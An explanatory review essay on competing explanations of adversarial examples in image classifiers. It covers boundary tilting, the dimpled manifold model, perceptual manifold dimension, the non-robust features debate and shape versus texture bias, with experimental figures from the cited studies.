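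Classifiers with certified defences, which Pal and colleagues point to, are better evidence against inevitability than the example of people. These defences come with a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture, and they have achieved useful guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The proof doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for an error. For each picture the classifier labels correctly, it therefore rules out the claim that every classifier must fail within the certified distance.

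## Is the boundary close because natural images fill so little of the input space?

Almost no combination of pixel values looks like a photograph. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and edges tend to continue, so natural images occupy only a thin part of the input space, called the data manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a rough idea of how thin it is for CIFAR-10, where 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation among pictures and 216 account for 95%.

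Training uses only pictures from this manifold, so the labels determine where the decision boundary crosses the manifold but not where it runs in the thousands of other directions. The boundary could cross steeply and stay far from most pictures, or it could run almost alongside them.

In a two-dimensional analogy, the input space is a sheet of paper, and natural pictures are the points on a horizontal line across it, with dogs on the left half and trucks on the right. A classifier is a second line that divides the sheet in two. If the second line is vertical and passes through the midpoint of the first, it labels every picture correctly, and a dog 5 cm from the midpoint is 5 cm from the boundary. If the second line is tilted about the midpoint until it is only 5 degrees from horizontal, it still labels every picture correctly, but the same dog is now 0.4 cm from the boundary. The shortest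 path across the boundary then runs almost straight up or down the sheet instead of towards the trucks, which would explain why a perturbation that turns "dog" into "truck" doesn't look like a truck.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked this idea out for linear classifiers. They measured the learned boundary's tilt by its deviation angle, the angle between it and a reference boundary. The reference boundary assigns each picture to the class whose average picture is nearer. At 0 degrees, an attacker has to move a picture in the direction of the other class's average to change its assigned class, but close to 90 degrees a tiny step is enough. Tanay and Griffin treat the reference boundary as the least fragile, though it is not always the most accurate.

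Tilting changes a classifier's answers only if the pictures vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data, when the boundary tilts from angle θ1 to angle θ2, the share of pictures that change label is

(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ2) − arctan(r · tan θ1)],

where r is the spread of the pictures in the direction of the tilt, divided by their spread in the direction the boundary originally faced. If r is 0.001, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical picture.

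Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for the tilt. To test this, they returned to their task in which half of each picture is black or white, and replaced 5% of the pictures with random pixels. No classifier can do better than chance on those, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. A classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3 degrees. A second classifier, without the penalty, fitted every random picture in the training set and tilted by 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this second classifier were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

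They found the same pattern with handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the penalty, the angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty. Weakening the penalty further tilted the boundary mainly in directions in which the digits hardly vary.

They conjectured that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. Tilting may well be part of the cause, but overfitting is a doubtful one. In another experiment, they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, even those that originally had almost none. The classifier then misread only 1.5% of new digits, slightly better than before, yet a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could make it misclassify a digit. A boundary can therefore tilt almost completely while the classifier still does well on new pictures. *When adversarial examples are excusable* reports that adversarial examples were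 still common after training on 66 million artificial pictures, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation.

### The dimpled manifold model

A boundary might lie along the manifold even without overfitting, because of how training moves it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a flat sheet halfway up a box, covered by clusters of red and blue points in a chessboard pattern. The network they trained placed its boundary almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than separating them with the vertical walls we might expect.

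They divide training into two phases:

- In the clinging phase, the boundary moves quickly towards the sheet. Suppose it starts well above the sheet, so that the network labels every point below it blue. The blue points are already right, so training pushes the boundary down at the red ones. If it starts well below the sheet, training pushes it up at the blue points. In both cases it ends up close to the sheet.
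- In the dimpling phase, which is slower, training bends the boundary into shallow dimples until each cluster is on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply just above and below the sheet, and this steepness is also what makes small perturbations work.

On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. The boundary then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring clusters, which would explain why clean accuracy falls.

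The model also offers an explanation of how a network can learn from adversarial images with the wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary runs one unit below the cats and one unit above the pictures of guacamole. The attack moves the cats down two units and the guacamole up two, so the network swaps their labels. A second network trained on these pictures has to put its boundary above the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole, now labelled "cat". If it also leaves a gap of one unit, its boundary will run where the first network's did, so it will label ordinary pictures correctly. Shamir and colleagues don't think this necessarily contradicts the rival explanation, that the perturbations contain real patterns.

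Both phases were directly observable for simple artificial data in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is limited to the average distance from test pictures to the boundary of a ResNet-50, which fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the clinging phase, but the distance was already small before training began, so clinging can't be the only reason the boundary is close.

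### Do adversarial perturbations point off the manifold?

If the boundary runs alongside the manifold of natural images, the shortest path across the boundary should point away from the manifold more than a random direction does. Nobody knows exactly where the manifold lies, so Shamir and colleagues estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Slightly changing one of these numbers before rebuilding the image shows one way a natural image can vary.

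They split each adversarial perturbation into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the estimated manifold. The table's fourth column gives the length of a whole perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part, and the third gives the same ratio for a random direction. The last column shows how much longer the perturbations were when PGD had to stay on the manifold.

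| Collection | Dimensions of estimated manifold | Random direction: whole ÷ on-manifold part | Adversarial perturbation: whole ÷ on-manifold part | On-manifold attack ÷ ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The perturbations point mostly off the manifold, but so does almost any direction in a space this large. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations point away from the manifold more than chance would predict, and only slightly. An on-manifold attack needs perturbations about four to six times as long (last column). By the square-root rule for restricted attacks, however, confining PGD to the same number of random dimensions would also lengthen the perturbations, by the factors in the third column. In this test, the manifold therefore hardly differs from a random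 subspace of the same dimension.

The revised paper gives less prominence to the claim of perpendicularity. The first version's abstract singled it out as something the experiments strongly supported, but the revised abstract doesn't mention it. Let's Play Index's page *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* reproduces the first abstract with the description of a Yannic Kilcher video that disputes the model.

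The estimate of the manifold was also rough. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while a typical adversarial perturbation was only about 0.3 long. (The autoencoder's stated mean squared error implies a smaller gap of about 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation.) We therefore can't be sure where the manifold is at the scale of an adversarial perturbation. This may be why *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found instead that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

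The on-manifold perturbations at least looked meaningful, whereas the off-manifold ones looked like noise. One on-manifold perturbation shortened a plane's wings and coloured it to look more like a bird.

Artificial pictures allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows the manifold. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, confining the attack to the true manifold made it over 90% less effective. Adding small perturbations to the training pictures had a similar effect. The pictures that remained vulnerable were close to the true border between the classes and were hard for people to classify too. This is the best evidence for the general idea because the experiments changed how much of the off-manifold space the attacker could use or the network had seen. It is also some reason for hope about defences such as diffusion purification, which try to move a picture back onto the manifold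 before classifying it. However, in the same work, robustness was harder to achieve in higher dimensions.

*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports that aligning a network's gradients with the main ways the data vary made it more robust to gradient-based attacks. It would be good to repeat this with attacks that don't need a gradient.

Shamir and colleagues describe transfer as the main open problem for their model. They hope the shared shape of the manifold will explain it. But thousands of directions lead off the manifold, and the model doesn't explain why separately trained networks should be vulnerable along the same ones.

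### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved part of this account for a simple case, in which the data lie exactly in a flat subspace. For example, suppose every picture has two pixels and the second is always zero. At each step, training changes a first-layer unit's weights by a multiple of the input picture, so the weight on the second pixel keeps its random initial value. That weight has no effect on real pictures, but an attacker who changes the second pixel can use it to alter the output.

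The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, where training adjusts only the first layer. The inputs have d dimensions, and the data have no variation in ℓ of them. At any point x in the data subspace, the gradient in the unused directions has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with high probability, where k is the number of units active at x. If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.47, which is large for a network whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

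A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope could flatten out after a short distance. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a perturbation in the unused directions changes the network's answer, and that its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ counts the active units that push towards the other answer. The direction is the same for every picture, apart from a reversal between the two classes, so the theorem also predicts universal perturbations. The limit on the length barely depends on d if most dimensions are unused, while the length of a typical picture grows with √d.

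For pictures of realistic size, this second result guarantees very little. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which allows no more than eight hidden units for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. If a quarter of the units count towards k′ and the output is 1, the limit on the perturbation's length is about 45, and no CIFAR-10 picture is longer than 55. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof, and the mechanism doesn't seem to need such small networks.

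Their experiments support the mechanism more directly. If leftover starting weights cause the fragility, smaller starting weights should reduce it. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights moved the boundary further away in the unused directions and made ordinary attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. A penalty on large weights shrinks the leftover weights at every step, so it should also help, and it did in small two- and three-dimensional examples.

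Neither remedy is likely to be enough for photographs. They vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so training does change the weights in those directions, though *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* proposes that it may do so too slowly. Shamir and colleagues also trained their small artificial networks with a penalty on large weights, and the boundary still stayed close to the data.

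The mechanism also can't explain transfer, where a perturbation computed for one network fools another. In this mechanism, the perturbation's direction depends only on the random starting weights, so networks with different starting weights would have unrelated weaknesses. If leftover weights were the main cause of fragility, perturbations should rarely transfer.

### Perceptual manifolds

These accounts all start from how few dimensions the data have. Salvatore and colleagues instead consider how many dimensions a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class has, meaning the set of inputs the network confidently classifies as that class. They argue that the perceptual manifold for cats, for example, fills so much of the input space that every picture of anything else is close to it.

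To sample this set, they started from a picture of random pixels and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's probability for "cat" until it passed 90%. Whenever a pixel value left the permitted range, they reset it to the nearest limit. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the dimension in two ways.

The first estimate, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

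(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is very large.

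The figure of about 3,060 dimensions (out of 3,072) for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is a participation ratio. The natural pictures in a class have only about 10 dimensions by the same measure. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural classes. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

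They use an ellipsoid to show why dimension might affect distance. Take a random point in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and an ellipsoid of d dimensions with a random centre. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second is how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface in the other directions. For D = 3,072 and the radii they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

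The actual distance therefore falls from about 22 to 7, but a step of 0.25 is enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every picture. The distance in the ellipsoid model is far too large to explain perturbations that small. The result also depends on R as much as on d. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would be about 21.6 away, hardly closer than a single point.

### CLIP and the 18 networks

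CLIP learns to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes. Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold for a text as all pictures whose similarity score with that text is at least 0.6. The participation ratio was about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" when pictures were restricted to CIFAR-10's size. It was over 135,000 at full size, with phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". The control text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave about the same figure. The samples looked like noise in every case.

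The control shows that the high dimension does not depend on the meaning of the text. Salvatore and colleagues take this as further evidence of misalignment, but it could also mean that the sampling method largely determines the result. The threshold is also oddly high. Natural pictures typically score only about 0.3 against a matching description, so CLIP's perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" probably contains hardly any photographs of bedrooms.

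Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell. Even in the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. The fall was uneven. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. Another, with 71% robust accuracy, had a ratio of only 80 for deer, and some of its samples for deer, dogs and horses were recognisable. Networks trained on ImageNet showed a similar trend.

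Salvatore and colleagues had also predicted that perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions would be further from a starting picture of random noise. This held too, with squared distances of about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. Distances from natural pictures were slightly shorter but closely correlated with those from noise.

### How much does the dimension explain?

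The trend across networks is a correlation, and adversarial training changes too many other things for it to show that dimension is the cause.

A more serious problem is that the same network and class could have very different participation ratios depending on where the search starts. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks. Gradient ascent seems to have changed the noise so little that the samples kept its spread. If the search started from photographs of trucks instead, an ordinary network would probably classify them as cats after a tiny change. The samples would still vary about as much as photographs of trucks do, with a participation ratio of perhaps 10 instead of 3,060.

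This also means that the two predictions are not really independent. Samples that move only a short distance from the noise keep its high dimension, while samples that have to move far can lose it, so a link between dimension and distance is partly built into the method. It is still striking that an ordinary network will confidently label nearly pure noise "cat" after such a small change, but the small distance is what we were trying to explain.

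The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because the natural pictures come from a collection of photographs, while the network's samples come from a search through all possible inputs. People would accept many pictures that no camera would take, such as a cat covered in faint noise. How much this matters depends on the measure. If pixel values in natural pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel would raise the participation ratio only from 10 to about 13, and even noise of 0.3 would raise it to only about 60. The neighbour method uses small distances, so faint noise would affect it much more. The gap between people and networks is probably real, but nobody has measured the full set of pictures that people would accept.

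In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of a different class instead of from noise. They let the image change only within a random slice of the input space, and increased the number of dimensions in the slice until the search could reliably reach a probability of 50% for the target class. If this takes a slice of s dimensions, the class region has about 3,072 − s dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions, so the high dimension isn't just a result of starting from noise.

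But across a large number of networks, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust, both to Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10-C. Training on more images raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both this study and the 2026 paper, which doesn't cite the earlier study.

The two findings may be compatible, because Fort and colleagues measured robustness to corruptions rather than attacks, and measured dimension differently. But robustness to noise and adversarial robustness are usually correlated on CIFAR-10, so the opposite results still need an explanation. Without one, there is little reason to expect that training a network to have lower-dimensional class regions would make it more robust.

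## Do networks rely on real patterns that people do not see?

Accounts based on the data manifold don't explain why separately trained networks are weak in the same directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share these weaknesses because the directions carry real information about the label. Photographs of dogs might share a faint regularity that no person notices but that predicts "dog" well, even in new photographs. Training rewards a network for using this regularity, and an attacker can reverse it with an equally faint change.

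### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this is still true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ for every picture:

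average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

The faint difference in brightness from the earlier example (0.005 either side of mid-grey, with noise of 0.1) is a feature of this kind. For 3,072 values, the average of y · f(x) is about 0.94, out of a possible 1. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, the average becomes −0.94. Andrew Ilyas explains in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* that a dog's floppy ear is robust by comparison, because it still indicates "dog" after a small change to its pixels.

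Ordinary training does not account for this difference. Suppose a classifier can use two measurements, with averages of 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is 84% accurate. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. It makes fewer than one error in a million, but its boundary is only 0.10 from the average of either class, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first measurement.

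This is the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, except that the tilt comes from real information rather than from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed classes, adversarial training acts roughly as if the data varied more in every direction than they do. The classifier therefore gives less weight to the second measurement.

### Filtering the training pictures

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then train a network normally. They had no list of these features, so they used an adversarially trained, or robust, network to filter them out. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a truck. They altered the truck step by step until the robust network's last layer before the output produced nearly the same values for both pictures, then labelled the altered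 truck "frog". Any features the robust network ignores still come from the truck, so on average they are unrelated to the label.

As a control, they repeated this with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original test pictures.

| Training | Clean | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
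| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the pictures are different. Anyone who claims that a standard ingredient of training makes networks fragile regardless of the data has to explain this result. But it doesn't show that the data alone are responsible, because the filter had already been adversarially trained and passed on some of what it had learned.

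The robustness also depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built similar datasets and tested networks with AutoAttack. At an L2 limit of 0.5, a network trained on one of these datasets kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the original figure. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, one network kept 12.4% and another, in a different set-up, kept 3.5%.

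### Learning from the wrong labels

The other experiment did the reverse and left only non-robust features to connect the pictures with the right classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training picture, within an L2 limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen label, and then used that label in the training set. They chose the labels at random in one version and moved every class one place along the list in the other, so that cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog".

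They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted ones. Guessing would give 10%. For ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The result for shifted labels is surprising because a child who learned from these pictures would call every cat a deer and score zero on the real test. The network could have learned the same rule, since every cat in training was labelled "deer", but it gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of ordinary test pictures. It can only have learned the true classes from the perturbations, which look like noise. Each cat labelled "deer" carried a faint pattern that the first network associated with deer, and real photographs of deer evidently contain that pattern too. If the perturbations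 had only exploited flaws in the first network, the new network would have learned those flaws, which would not have helped it classify new pictures.

Shared patterns of this kind would also explain transfer. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set. The first network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set.

Other explanations are still possible. Shamir and colleagues attribute the same result to the shape of the decision boundary, and Gorton and Lewis attribute it to overlap between features inside the network.

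### Leakage and copying

The online journal *Distill* published comments on this work in August 2019, with replies in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

The perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. A perturbation towards "frog" could make a picture slightly greener, and when the labels are random, no other visible feature predicts them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features account for at least a quarter of the gain over guessing. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. On the shifted set, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so these traces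 can't explain that set's more startling result.

Eric Wallace suggested instead that the second network was copying the first, a process called distillation. A network's wrong answers can pass on useful knowledge. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on this mistake will also learn to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis, because copied features help with new pictures only if they predict the true labels.

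The reply seems right, but it makes the result less surprising. We already knew that the first network's features predict the labels, since ordinary training gives 95% accuracy on test pictures. The new finding is that a barely visible change can carry some of those features.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

The most damaging objection to the title, if not to the experiments, came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten others of the same design, then looked for perturbations that would fool the first and leave the others alone. The search minimised

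(loss of the target network for the wrong label) + (average loss of the ten others for the true label).

With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network predict the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. The figures for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues.

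| Perturbations in the training set | True label on test pictures | Shifted label on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 limit 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Same, made with a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, L2 limit 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
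| Nakkiran, non-transferring, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned to call cats deer. A perturbation can therefore fool one network without containing any pattern that would help another recognise the target class. The non-transferring perturbations may still contain useful patterns of some kind, because the search for them includes a term that makes other networks more confident in the true class.

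Engstrom and colleagues accept the finding and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, although their title suggests they did. They also point out that networks learned nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. Their argument that networks prefer the non-robust patterns to the visible ones is weaker. It held in their own experiment, but with ordinary PGD under the L-infinity limit, Nakkiran's network chose the shifted label more often than the true one.

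Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting clearly caused the fragility here, and the result resembles Tanay and Griffin's experiment with random pictures.

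Both causes therefore exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Removing every non-robust feature from the data would not remove the bugs, and an attacker with access to the network could look for those instead.

### Other ways of learning

Networks can also learn from pictures without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues used three such methods, which train a network to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They trained networks on filtered pictures with each method and with ordinary labelled training. They then put a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary pictures.

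For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels but 0.074 with the matching method. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not "real" features but shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. In the non-robust set, a picture labelled "frog" may look like a truck, and little in the training of a method that doesn't use labels would make it learn the faint frog pattern. For example, a pattern that predicts labels in real photographs can be useless for filling in a missing patch.

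Their results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Perturbations made for one network trained with labels also fooled other architectures trained with labels, but transferred poorly to networks trained by another method, even those with the same architecture. If any good learner could find these patterns in the photographs, the training method shouldn't matter so much.

### Buckner's artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a way to describe patterns that predict well but seem tied to one kind of learner. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he argues that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts, which are patterns that come from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. Lens flare is an everyday example. The landscape contains no ring of light, so taking the ring for an object is a mistake. But the flare depends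 on where the sun is, and someone who understands lenses can use it to work out the sun's position.

Non-robust features might be similar. If so, we would lose information by treating them as errors, but it would be naive to treat them as knowledge about dogs. The journal version, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, leaves the question of which features are artefacts to further research.

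The riddle in the preprint's title goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence doesn't determine which word to use in predictions. Nakkiran makes a closely related complaint about the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural pictures but differs elsewhere. Both features give the same accuracy on natural pictures, so something other than the data has to favour the one that people would use.

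The artefact proposal fits the poor transfer between learning methods better than either "bug" or "feature" does. But it classifies the patterns without yet explaining them, since it doesn't predict which ones a given network will pick up or how small a change will reverse them.

### Texture and shape

Some differences between people and networks are easier to see. Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured how much standard networks depend on texture versus shape. They also made a version of ImageNet without the usual texture information. Ilyas and colleagues report that training on it improved robustness to certain corruptions.

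In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the outline of one object with the surface of another. Shape had some influence on a network's answers for manufactured objects but little or none for animals. The network could not identify glass figurines or outline drawings, though it recognised some silhouettes. The team suspected that networks respond to local pieces of an edge but not to the overall shape. A follow-up, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describes how networks classified a teapot by its golf-ball texture.

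However, "texture bias" may be too simple a name for the difference between networks and people. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks leaned slightly towards shape, identifying it in 35% of such mixed pictures and the texture in 27%. People did better at both, with 87% for shape and 56% for texture, although they were told which to name.

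Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or were filled with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object.

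None of this shows that texture makes networks fragile. A feature is non-robust if a tiny change can reverse it, whether or not it is a texture. Fur, for example, is a texture that people can see, and hiding it may take a large change.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures in which the same patches, arranged differently, depict different objects. Networks varied in how well they recognised both, and those that did better also tended to be more robust to noise. That variation suggests that not all deep networks are weak at processing overall shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames convolutional networks' weakness with shape on their architecture and argues that more data won't fix it, but also calls the literature on shape and texture "split and unresolved".

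### Perturbations that affect people

People may be able to see some of the patterns in adversarial perturbations. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations computed for many networks, and recognisable shapes, such as a frog, appeared in the result. The parts of a perturbation containing these shapes were also more effective at fooling networks than the rest, although they covered a smaller area. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be a faint, incomplete image of the target class, obscured by noise specific to one network.

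Perturbations can also influence what people choose. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which optimising images to control the output of adversarially trained networks also changed how people categorised the images. Other groups used such images to alter responses in the visual cortex of monkeys, and one found that robust networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

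These experiments use a network in place of a person, so the effect is a form of transfer, and they would not reveal weaknesses peculiar to human vision. They also suggest that adversarial training makes a network's features more like the ones people use.

### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

If networks differ from people because networks use non-robust features, a network that doesn't use them should categorise pictures much as people do, though usually with lower clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim this, but it is a natural prediction from their account. Reznik and colleagues tested it with four ImageNet networks trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255.

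They looked for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagree. For example, one network should answer "lion" and the other "race car". An image generator produced candidates, and a search adjusted its 130 inputs to minimise

−log(probability of "lion" in network 1) − log(probability of "race car" in network 2).

The generator kept the pictures object-like, so that people could usually recognize something in them. There were 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Each picture went to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two labels.

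Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

The average agreement over the four networks had to be 50%, even if all four were very good, because the two networks always give opposite answers and the person has to choose one of them. But no network agreed with people much more often than the others did. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. None of the four is therefore close to being a model of human categorisation.

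Pictures designed to make other networks disagree give a fairer measure of the gap between networks and people. The four networks agreed with people on these pictures 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, agreement with people had no significant correlation with robust accuracy, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

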